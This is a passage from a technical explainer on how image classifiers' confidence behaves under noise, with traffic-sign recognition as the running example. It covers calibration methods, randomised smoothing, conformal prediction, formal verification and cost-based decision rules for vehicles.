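Another approach is to clean the image before classification, without changing the classifier. A simple denoiser splits the image into wave patterns and shrinks each one according to how much of it is probably noise. If a pattern has variance S in clean images and the noise adds variance N, the best multiplier is S/(S + N). A coarse pattern with S = 100N keeps 99% of its strength. For a fine pattern with S = N/4, the multiplier is 0.2, which removes 96% of the noise variance but also reduces the sign's detail in that pattern to a fifth of its strength.

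Denoising networks can do better because they learn what images usually look like, but their output is still partly a guess. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8, the strokes they share stay sharp and the rest turn grey. A generative denoiser may instead draw a crisp 8, and the classifier can then be highly confident in that digit even though the noisy image was ambiguous.

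In theory, denoising can't add information about the class, so a perfect classifier would gain nothing from it. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) measured what real classifiers gain on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.25. Denoising cut the error rate from 71.1% to 63.3% with 1,000 training images, but only from 35.8% to 33.8% with 35,000. GTSRB has about 39,000 training images, so a sign classifier trained on it might see a gain closer to 2 percentage points, although the task is different.

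*Restore What Matters* (2026) gives two examples from face recognition in which restoring an image made recognition worse. In one, the restored image looked better but matched the right person less well. In the other, it looked no better, and restoration artefacts pushed the right person well down the list of matches. The images were degraded by effects such as air turbulence, not sensor noise.

Denoising and classifying an image together may avoid some of this. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) presents a method that refines the image and the logits together, using each to guide the other. With noise replacing 15% or 30% of the pixels, the method beat separate denoising and classification on every image set except the simplest. Diffusion models usually need many passes per image, which is a serious drawback in a moving car.

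### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves the image and the network unchanged and divides every logit by one number, the temperature T:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Changing T doesn't affect which class has the highest logit, so accuracy can't change.

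The earlier two-class model gives the right temperature directly. If the true class's logit minus its rival's has mean m̄ and standard deviation s across images, the best temperature is s²/2m̄. Take m̄ = 4.5 and s = 3 on clean images, and let every image have a gradient length of 100, with no drift. Noise then adds (100σ)² to the variance:

| σ | Accuracy | Best T | Mean confidence, T = 1.0 | Mean confidence, T = 3.8 |
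|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 1.0 | 93% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 89% | 1.4 | 93% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 3.8 | 93% | 78% |

The temperature fitted on clean images leaves the classifier 15 points overconfident at σ = 0.05. The temperature fitted at σ = 0.05 makes it 18 points underconfident on clean images. The clean stop sign with a margin of 4.6 would then get 77% confidence instead of 99%, and the 90% rule would reject it. With either temperature, mean confidence barely changes from clean images to σ = 0.05, while accuracy falls by 15 points.

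Tests on real networks show the same weakness. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 9.4 points to 1.6. For EVA, another recent network, it increased the error by 1.8 points at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 3.4 at the fifth. These networks tend to be underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raises their confidence, which worsens calibration once accuracy has collapsed. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found no benefit on satellite images with added cloud. For one group of networks, the average calibration error was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after.

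#### Fitting on corrupted images

Adding noisy images to the fitting set gives a better average temperature, but the table shows that any single value is a compromise between noise levels. A developer could fit one temperature per noise level and have the car's software estimate σ from smooth parts of the image. This would work only to the extent that the estimate is accurate and the real noise resembles the noise used for fitting.

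The temperature can also vary from image to image. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested such a method on CIFAR-100 images with many kinds of corruption. Ordinary temperature scaling did especially badly under heavy noise. The adaptive method had a lower average calibration error at all five corruption strengths, and it also beat another method that used extra images from outside the training distribution. Its error still rose as the corruption got stronger.

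### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. It averages their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

If noise leaves two networks in an ensemble at 99% and 95% confidence in "stop" but pushes a third down to 20%, their average is 71%. The disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence, and the majority can keep the label correct. Ensembles can't help when the noise misleads every member in the same way.

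Using an ensemble improves accuracy modestly. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), a standard ensemble reached 91.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.7% for a single network. At the highest corruption strength, the ensemble reached 56.1% and the single network 53.5%. The paper's shortcut, which creates new ensemble members by adding noise to a network's weights, reached 55.1% at that strength but improved calibration less than the standard ensemble did.

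In *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing*, Denoodt and Oramas (2025) measured 3.34 GB of memory for an ensemble of ten small networks against 0.35 GB for one, with ten times the computation. They also found that ensembles have a limitation when there are many classes. On heavily distorted speech from 251 speakers, averaging ten sharply peaked predictions left a handful of peaks, when the probabilities should have been nearly equal for all speakers. A ten-member ensemble of sign classifiers could have the same problem with 43 classes.

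### Variance across parts of the image

Denoodt and Oramas's own method looks for disagreement inside one network. Many convolutional networks produce a set of logits for each region of the image and then average them. The method takes the standard deviation of each class's logit across the regions, averages these over the classes to get σ̄, and turns the result into a temperature for that image:

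$$T = \max\bigl(\alpha(\bar\sigma+\beta),\,1\bigr)$$

The constants α and β come from a validation set. Suppose α = 1 and β = −2. A clean sign with σ̄ = 2.5 gets T = 1, so its confidence stays the same. A noisy sign with σ̄ = 4 gets T = 2. Confidence in the earlier misreading of a stop sign as "no entry" would then drop from 97% to 85%, and the 90% rule would reject it. The rule would also reject a correct "stop" reading whose confidence dropped from 98% to 88%.

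On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty measure σ̄ grew with Gaussian noise roughly in step with the loss of accuracy. The plain network and the one with a fixed temperature became overconfident at high noise levels, but the new method did not. This result is surprisingly good, because single regions gave the right class only 27% of the time. The method leaves the labels unchanged and adds negligible memory and computation. However, the CIFAR-10 tests on noisy images measured only how uncertain the predictions were, and the calibration plots cover only clean images. The tests also did not include traffic signs, where a region at the edge of a speed-limit sign may contain no digits.

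### Noise inside the network

Liu (2026), in *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise*, adds randomness to a network's activations during training and switches it off afterwards. At each position x in a late layer, the method multiplies the activations by

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\exp(\gamma\,\psi(x))}{\text{average of }\exp(\gamma\,\psi)\text{ over all positions}}$$

where ψ is a smooth random pattern and γ sets the strength. The multipliers are always positive and average 1, so the method strengthens some regions and weakens others without deleting any. Dropout, an older technique, sets random activations to zero.

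With γ = 0.1, ResNet-50's average calibration error over seven ImageNet-C corruptions fell from 10.5 points to 5.6, compared with 8.4 for dropout. Under Gaussian noise, the error fell from 15.6 points to 7.6, while accuracy stayed at about 31%. The method requires retraining but adds no computation at inference.

The strength, γ, has to be chosen carefully. At γ = 0.27, accuracy on the corrupted images dropped from 38% to 28%. At γ = 0.35, accuracy was 5%, yet the calibration error was only 4.3 points, the lowest in the sweep. The error was low because the network was almost always wrong and had very low confidence, so Liu rightly counts this result as a failure.

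### Weighting features by their reliability

*Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (Ditzel, Jaziri and colleagues, 2025) presents a GTSRB classifier that estimates how far noise could have altered each pixel's features. The classifier first converts the image into two simpler forms. One keeps the proportions of red and green and discards brightness. The other records which neighbours of each pixel are darker than it, which captures edges and symbols.

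The system estimates the noise level σ from the smoothest tenth of the image and calculates how much that noise would disturb each feature. If σ is 5 grey levels, noise alone gives the difference between two pixels a standard deviation of about 7. A difference of 100 levels is then almost certainly a real edge, but a difference of 5 could easily be noise. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a score between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which measures the reliability of an input feature, not of the final label. The first two layers of the network give unreliable pixels less weight.

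The results don't yet support the idea, though it suits noisy signs well. With the full training set, an ordinary network was 98.6% accurate, and the best hybrid that used reliability weights was 98.1% accurate. With at most five training images per class, the same hybrid reached 79.8% and the ordinary network 76.2%. The neighbour comparison alone, without weights, reached 80.2%, so the weights don't explain the gain. Adding them to the neighbour comparison lowered its accuracy to 66.3%. Ditzel and colleagues suggest that weighting can suppress details the network needs. They didn't test added noise or measure calibration error.

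### Noise that was absent from training

Gaussian noise training carries over well to other noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet test, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 67.5% under shot noise (photon noise), and from 38.0% to 66.4% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Those gains are as large as the gain under Gaussian noise itself. Their CIFAR-10 networks show both the benefit and its limits:

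| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Lower contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Average over all changes tested | 76.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |

Training with the stronger noise made the network perform worse on average than training without noise. For a car that also drives in fog, the upper limit on σ matters as much as whether to train with noise.

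Training a network on independent noise may help less on the road than in the laboratory, because camera noise is correlated between pixels and JPEG compression removed most of the benefit on ImageNet. Developers could add the training noise to raw sensor values and then run the camera's own processing, which would give the noise similar correlations. Mixed augmentation covers more conditions but can also fail. In Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' sign test, a network trained with AugMix did much worse in heavy rain than one trained on clean images alone.

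Of the calibration methods, a fixed temperature carries over worst. Liu's internal noise did better without any noisy training images. It cut the calibration error under shot noise from 17.1 points to 8.3, but barely changed the error under defocus blur, which was already low. Denoodt and Oramas's method also needs no noisy training images, and it responded to image distortion as well as Gaussian noise. It failed on affine changes, such as rotating or stretching the image, because the regions agreed more as the network's accuracy fell. The temperature therefore stayed near 1, and the confidence was about as unreliable as before scaling.

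## What can be guaranteed about confidence under noise?

Repeated testing can put a firm limit on how often noise lowers the confidence on one image. Proofs can cover every small change to an image, but they usually apply to a modified classifier, or to changes much smaller than those from faint Gaussian noise. Neither method guarantees calibrated confidence under noise that the developer didn't anticipate.

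### Counting failures

Suppose a tester wants to know how often noise pushes the confidence on one stop sign below 90%. The simplest method is to add fresh noise to the picture n times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on q:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the 3/n bound on the failure rate comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. If 3,000 draws produce no failure, the bound is 0.1%. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million draws without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

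The bound assumes nothing about the network, but it covers only that image and that noise model. Draws at σ = 0.02 give no bound for σ = 0.05, for the correlated noise of a real camera, or for another image of a stop sign. Testing all 12,630 GTSRB test images with 3,000 draws each takes about 38 million runs. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about 630 of them could be wrong. To be 95% sure that every bound holds, the tester needs about four times as many draws per image.

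### Finding rare failures faster

Estimating a rare failure rate takes far more draws than bounding it. To estimate a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate, a tester needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million draws.

Importance sampling needs fewer draws than ordinary sampling because it uses noise that often causes failures and then gives each failure less weight. For the stop sign with a margin of 4.6, a gradient length of 100 and no drift, noise at σ = 0.0097 changes the label about once in a million draws. If the tester centres the noise on the nearest point of the boundary instead, half of the draws change the label. The tester then weights each failure by its probability density under the original noise divided by its density under the shifted noise. This weight is about 1/80,000 at the boundary and smaller beyond it. About 540 shifted draws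 give the same precision as 100 million ordinary ones.

The saving is so large because this example has one flat boundary. A real classifier can fail in many directions, and the tester has to find them before sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* does this for MicronNet, a compact traffic-sign network with 98.7% accuracy on GTSRB. The researchers took one correctly classified 32 × 32 image from each class and added noise with σ = 0.2. They trained a much smaller network on 40,000 examples to predict which inputs MicronNet misclassifies. An optimiser then searched for the shortest noise vector that the small network predicted would cause an error, excluded the region behind it, and searched again. After 72 hours it had found 100 such points. Many more remained, but the researchers stopped there and sampled noise around those 100.

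| Method | Draws for 10% relative error | Estimate divided by the reference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 18.2 million | 1.0 |
| Importance sampling | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Upper-bound version | 118,000 | 14.3 |
| Upper-bound version, repeated search | 199,000 | 9.5 |

The estimated error rate was about 2 in a million. The upper-bound versions are designed to overestimate it, to be safe. At σ = 0.125, where errors are rarer, importance sampling needed about 659 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling, although the researchers calculated how many draws ordinary sampling would need instead of running it.

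By the usual formula, a rate of 2 in a million would take 50 million ordinary draws, while 18.2 million draws fits a rate of 5.5 in a million, so the error rate is probably uncertain by a factor of two or three. The saving in draws also leaves out the 72-hour search. If a small network classifies 10,000 images a second, 18.2 million ordinary draws take only half an hour. The method saves time when failures are rarer or each run is slow, as in a driving simulator. A more serious risk is that the 100 points miss an important group of errors. The sampler would then hardly ever visit that group, and the estimate could be too low without any warning.

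The experiment counted wrong labels. A tester could count readings below 90% confidence in the same way, but would have to retrain the small network to predict these low-confidence readings.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling alone can't rule out a harmful change that no draw happened to hit. Randomised smoothing can, for changes up to a certain length, by building a new classifier out of the old one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this vote and gave a procedure for computing it:

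1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the votes, with a 0.1% chance of error.
3. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

No change to the image shorter than R can alter the majority vote. The short formula assumes that every vote for another class could go to a single runner-up, which then has a share of at most 1 − p. With separate bounds p_A and p_B for the top two classes, the radius is

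$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A change of that length could alter one pixel value by 148 grey levels, or a thousand values by almost 5 levels each. Without smoothing, a change of only 0.046 was enough to make the classifier misread the stop sign in the running example.

The proof uses the half-space picture again. Changing the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The classifier that loses votes fastest, among all those that give the candidate a share p of the votes, has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. With this classifier, the candidate's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ) after a move of length L, and reaches one half when L = σΦ⁻¹(p). Because this is the worst case, that radius holds for any network, however large or irregular.

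Smoothing is slow and lowers accuracy. With 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Their best classifier at a radius of 0.5 was 67% accurate, and it was both correct and certified at that radius on 49% of test images. At a radius of 3, the best result was only 12%. Classifying an image by a vote over 100 noisy copies, without certifying a radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. The original network also has to classify very noisy copies well, so developers normally train it on noise of the same strength. The accuracy loss is worst for small images, because the same σ destroys more of their detail.

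### A guarantee for the confidence itself

The vote ignores how confident the network is about each copy, so a copy classified as "stop" at 51% counts as much as one at 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, compared certified radius with softmax confidence and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet photographs had a large radius and low confidence, and some CIFAR-10 images had a small radius and high confidence.

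They therefore average the confidence scores instead of the votes. If the average score for a class is at least p, then after any change of length L it is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{L}{\sigma}\right)$$

If a classifier's average confidence over noisy copies of an image is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, then after a change of length 0.25 to the image, the average is still at least Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 0.74. The average has to be estimated by sampling, and 100,000 noisy copies give an estimate within 0.6 percentage points, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error.

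This bound is often too pessimistic because it allows for a network that gives 100% to some noisy copies and 0% to the rest. A network that gives every noisy copy 55% keeps its average at 55% after any shift, but the simple bound falls below one half after a shift of only 0.03. Kumar and colleagues get a stronger bound by using the whole distribution of scores. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies have a score of at least 0.90. After a shift of 0.25, at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or 91%, still do, so the average is at least 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.82. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the stronger bound certified clearly more images.

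Both bounds apply only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network's confidence on the same stop sign can still fall from 99% to 65%. The certificate also does not cover calibration, as Kumar and colleagues point out. If the smoothed classifier reads a stop sign as "no entry" with an average confidence of 0.95, the same formula guarantees that its confidence in the wrong label will stay high.

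The bounds also concern the worst possible shift, so they fit random noise poorly. Noise with σ = 0.02 has a typical length of 1.1 on a 32 × 32 image. For a shift that long, the formula guarantees an average confidence of only 0.3%.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which underlies the certificate and limits how well any test can tell two distributions apart, gives a much better figure for random noise. Adding faint noise with σ = 0.02 and then smoothing noise with σ = 0.25 is equivalent to adding noise once with σ = √(0.02² + 0.25²) = 0.2508. In 3,072 dimensions, the distributions of noisy copies at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.2508 still overlap heavily, so an average confidence of 0.95 can't fall below about 0.92 for any network, provided no pixel values are clipped. This floor applies to the average over draws of the faint noise, so confidence can be lower for a single draw. The floor also drops quickly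 as the faint noise increases, to about 0.53 at σ = 0.05.

#### Faster certificates, and certificates without sampling

Run time is still the main obstacle. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reduces it by adjusting the number of copies for each image during sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a locally linear version of the network. This method certified images nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the same speed-up applied to the 2019 time of 110 seconds per image, each image would still take about 11 seconds. Newer hardware would shorten this, but a car needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

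*LipNeXt* (2026) replaces smoothing with a limit on the network's slope, which gives a guarantee that holds with certainty, and extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. According to the paper, smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image and still leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly.

A limit on the network's slope can directly guarantee a minimum confidence. Suppose no difference between two logits can change by more than 1 per unit of distance. Noise of length 1.1 then lowers the stop sign's margin from 4.6 to 3.5 at worst, and the confidence stays at 97% or above because the other 41 classes have much lower logits. The guarantee applies to the network the car actually uses, and it covers nearly every draw at σ = 0.02 because the length of the noise hardly varies. With the slope of 100 from the running example,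 the same calculation guarantees nothing. It is hard to train a network that has a slope of at most 1 and still separates the classes by a margin of 4.6.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single label, and the set should contain the correct class, for example, 90% of the time. It works with any trained classifier. The developer takes labelled calibration images that the network didn't train on and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct class. With 999 images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.60, the set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 40%.

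With a 40% threshold, a sign that the classifier scores as 65% "stop" and 35% "no entry" gets a set containing only "stop". At 55% and 45%, the set contains both classes, and a car's software could treat the sign as undecided. If no class reaches 40%, the set is empty.

The 90% guarantee depends on the new image coming from the same source as the 999 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 900 places 90% of the time. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the images does not change their joint probability. Calibrating on clean images and testing on noisy ones violates this condition. Noise tends to lower the probability that the classifier assigns to the right class, so the new score usually falls near the end of the ranking.

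Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, measured how far coverage falls. On clean ImageNet photographs their threshold covered the right class 90% of the time, with 1.2 classes per set on average. They then applied sets calibrated on clean images to ImageNet-C:

| Change | Strength (of 5) | Right class in the set | Empty set | Only wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
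| Gaussian noise | 3 | 50.9% | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 9.6% | 54.5% | 35.9% |
| Fog | 3 | 62.9% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| Fog | 5 | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% |
| Lower contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Lower contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

The last column is the share of images left after the other two. An empty set is at least a visible warning, and heavy noise produces many empty sets. But under the strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 0.38), more than a third of the images got a set that looked normal but held only wrong classes. This noise is much stronger than the faint noise in the running example, and a more robust network would lose less coverage. The results don't show what happens at σ = 0.02.

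Calibrating on noisy images restores the coverage guarantee for that mixture of noise. Methods that adjust for a shift need to know how much each image's probability has changed, or which predictions were wrong. Octadion and colleagues had neither kind of information, and a car on the road rarely does. Even without noise, the guarantee is an average over all images, so good coverage of common signs can hide poor coverage of rare ones.

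In GTSRB, thirty crops of one sign resemble each other more than they resemble a crop of a new sign, so they aren't exchangeable with it. A developer who uses one crop per sign from the test set's 12,630 crops has about 421 scores for calibration.

### Formal verification

A formal verifier tries to prove a statement about every image in a region, usually all the images whose pixel values each lie within ε of the original. It computes upper and lower limits on each unit's value, layer by layer. For example, if the input to a rectified unit lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2. The limits get looser with depth. When they are too loose to show whether the statement is true, the verifier splits the problem into one case where a rectified unit is on and one where it is off, and tries again. It finishes when it has proved every case or found a counterexample, but each split can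 double the number of cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network had 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) records 17 proofs and one counterexample for that network's 18 problems, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. On small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, where every pixel could change, the 2025 tools solved 62.5% of the problems. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of what verifiers can handle.

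Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, at a price in accuracy. The 2026 report gives these figures for CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy | Correct and proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 grey levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
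| Wide | 8 grey levels | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The competition also includes three GTSRB traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. The 45 problems use three images for each network, with changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. In 2025, the tools found counterexamples for 43 problems and proved none. Nine of the problems allow changes of only one grey level, so at least seven of those nine have counterexamples. This is a direct test on sign classifiers, though the networks are unusual and the images few.

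A verifier can itself have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They counted none from Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Most of these image problems concern labels, but a verifier can also check confidence. With 43 classes, the confidence in "stop" is at least 90% whenever the "stop" logit exceeds every other logit by at least 5.94, so the verifier can check confidence as a set of simple inequalities.

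A harder problem is that the region must be large. At σ = 0.02, the largest change among an image's 3,072 pixel values is typically about 19 grey levels, so a region that contains a typical noisy copy must allow at least that much change in every value. This is more than twice the limit of 8 grey levels, at which only about 35% of CIFAR-10 images were both classified correctly and proved robust.

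## What should a vehicle do when confidence in a sign falls?

A vehicle should usually classify the sign again from new images, because a sign stays in view for a second or more and the camera takes many pictures in that time. If confidence stays low, the right response depends on which sign it might be and how much harm each possible mistake would cause. For example, ignoring a low-confidence reading of a stop sign can be the most dangerous choice.

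### What a threshold trades away

Once a system has a confidence threshold, each reading is either certain or uncertain, and either correct or incorrect. This is how the 90% rule divides 1,000 noisy copies of the stop sign in the running example, at σ = 0.02 with drift:

| | Certain (90% or above) | Uncertain (below 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 580 | 323 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 89 |

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) uses two rates to describe such a table. The remaining error rate is the share of all readings that are certain but incorrect, here 0.8%. The remaining accuracy rate is the share that are certain and correct, here 58%. On the other 41%, the system abstains and the vehicle has to rely on something else. Lowering the threshold to 70% would raise the remaining accuracy rate to 81%,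 but also the remaining error rate to 4.2%.

Henne and colleagues plotted one rate against the other for every threshold from 0 to 99.5%, on GTSRB and two other image sets. They compared softmax confidence with several alternatives, including a deep ensemble of seven networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network 100 times with random units switched off and averages the results. Another alternative, learned confidence, gives the network an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training, the network's answer is a blend of its own probabilities (weight c) and the correct answer (weight 1 − c), with a penalty of −log c that grows as c falls. The network therefore learns to lower c mainly on images it would otherwise get wrong.

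The deep ensemble gave the best trade-off on GTSRB. Softmax, Monte Carlo dropout and learned confidence performed similarly, and Henne and colleagues found the softmax results surprisingly good. But softmax could not reach error rates as low as the other methods did. Since the highest threshold was 99.5%, some wrong readings must have had softmax confidence above that.

They attribute the good softmax results to the small size of their six-layer network. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence from a 16-layer network was much less useful for removing errors. The trade-off was also harsher, since cutting the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% left a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. None of these tests added noise, so a threshold chosen from these results could give very different rates on noisy road images.

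### A missed stop sign and a wrong speed limit

The two rates treat all signs alike, but mistakes differ in cost. Suppose that acting on a sign that isn't there costs C_false and failing to act on a real one costs C_miss. If the confidence p is calibrated, acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a needless stop does 5 units of harm and driving through a stop sign does 100, the car should stop whenever the probability of a stop sign is above 5/105, or about 5%. For a sign that allows the car to speed up to 120 km/h, speeding up wrongly is worse than staying slow needlessly. If the first does 50 units of harm and the second does 1, the car should wait until it is 98% sure before speeding up.

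The 90% rule handles both signs badly, because rejecting a correct reading can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. It discards a correct "stop" reading at 65%, so the car may drive into the junction as if there were no sign. It accepts a "speed limit 120" reading at 91%, though readings at that confidence are wrong about one time in eleven if the confidence is calibrated.

*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* builds such costs into the choice of sign. For ten GTSRB signs, it sets a cost in euros for each mix-up, based on estimates of fines and vehicle damage. As the car approaches, the system collects several softmax outputs in each short interval and estimates how often noise would make the classifier pick each class. For each label it could act on, the system calculates the average cost in the worst 10% of outcomes, and it prefers the label with the lowest average.

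Suppose there is a 4% chance that an apparent speed-limit sign is really a stop sign, and that this mistake would cost €100,000. The average cost is €4,000, but the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is €40,000, because those outcomes include all of the 4%. This second figure exceeds the study's €10,000 limit for acting, so the car would wait for a clearer view.

In the simulated approaches, σ fell from 0.12 in the first of six intervals to 0.02 at the sign, while the resolution rose. When the image was poor, the system usually chose the construction sign, whose action is to go slowly and with caution. Choosing by risk produced the correct action nearly 20% more often than choosing the most probable label. Part of that gain comes from signs that share an action, since confusing them does no harm. However, the method measures how much the classifier's answer varies, so a sign that the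 classifier misreads the same way every time appears safe.

Any such scheme depends on how it scores the severity of each error. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) grades each GTSRB mix-up from 0 (harmless) to 2 (may cause a serious accident). It gives a 2 to a stop sign read as a 60 km/h limit, and also to the reverse, because a car that stops without warning is a hazard too. But it gives a 0 to a stop sign read as a general danger sign, which is hard to defend because a danger sign doesn't require a car to stop. The paper also lists giving no output as a failure, since the car might then not respond to an important sign, but its safety score counts only wrong labels.

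### Combining frames

Suppose a classifier misses a stop sign in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row is 0.2¹⁰, about one in 10 million. If the misses come from a shared fault that affects either all ten frames or none, the chance is still 20%.

Even a small share of lasting faults removes most of the benefit. Suppose a dirty lens hides the same 5% of signs in every frame, and the classifier misses each of the others in about 16% of frames, with misses independent from frame to frame. The miss rate per frame is again 20%, but the chance of missing a sign in all ten frames is 5%.

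Accepting a sign after a single sighting also makes false alarms more likely. If each frame has a 1% chance of showing a false "stop", the chance of at least one in ten frames is 9.6%. Requiring three sightings in ten frames cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 9,000, and the car would still miss only about 1 real sign in 13,000. These figures assume that errors are independent from frame to frame.

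Photon noise and read-out noise are new in each frame. Dirt, condensation on the lens, darkness, low sun, defective pixels and fixed errors in the sensor's black level usually last for the whole approach. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in its simulation, where only motion blur and artificial backlight, such as headlights, change from one frame to the next.

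Misses are correlated across frames even when each frame has new noise, because some signs are harder to read than others. Suppose noise causes a miss in 40% of frames for half of the signs and in none for the rest. The average miss rate is 20%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in 19,000, over 500 times what it would be if every sign had a 20% miss rate.

Averaging the pixels of several frames before classification can restore more confidence than averaging their logits afterward. In the running example, noise with σ = 0.02 gives the margin a spread of 2 and a drift of −2. Averaging the logits of ten frames cuts the spread to 0.6 but leaves the drift unchanged, so the typical margin stays at 2.6 and the confidence at 93%. Averaging the pixels of ten frames lowers σ by a factor of √10, which reduces the drift to −0.2 and raises the typical confidence to almost 99%. Pixel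 averaging is harder in a moving car, because the software has to line up images of a sign that grows and shifts between frames.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A system can also estimate its chance of error from the conditions instead of from the network's confidence. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a way to do this at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, with traffic signs as the example. The wrapper is separate software around the classifier, which it treats as a black box. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) and Groß and colleagues describe the steps:

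1. The developer defines where the classifier is meant to work, for example on German roads. A scope check, which may use the car's GPS position, estimates the chance that the car is outside those limits.
2. The developer lists quality factors that could impair the image, such as rain or a dirty lens.
3. Software runs the classifier on labelled images and builds a decision tree from the quality factors. Each branch ends in a group of conditions with a similar error rate.
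4. Using new images that represent the intended conditions, the software counts the errors in each group and calculates an upper bound on the error rate.
5. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions, combines its bound with the scope check, and reports the result as the uncertainty.

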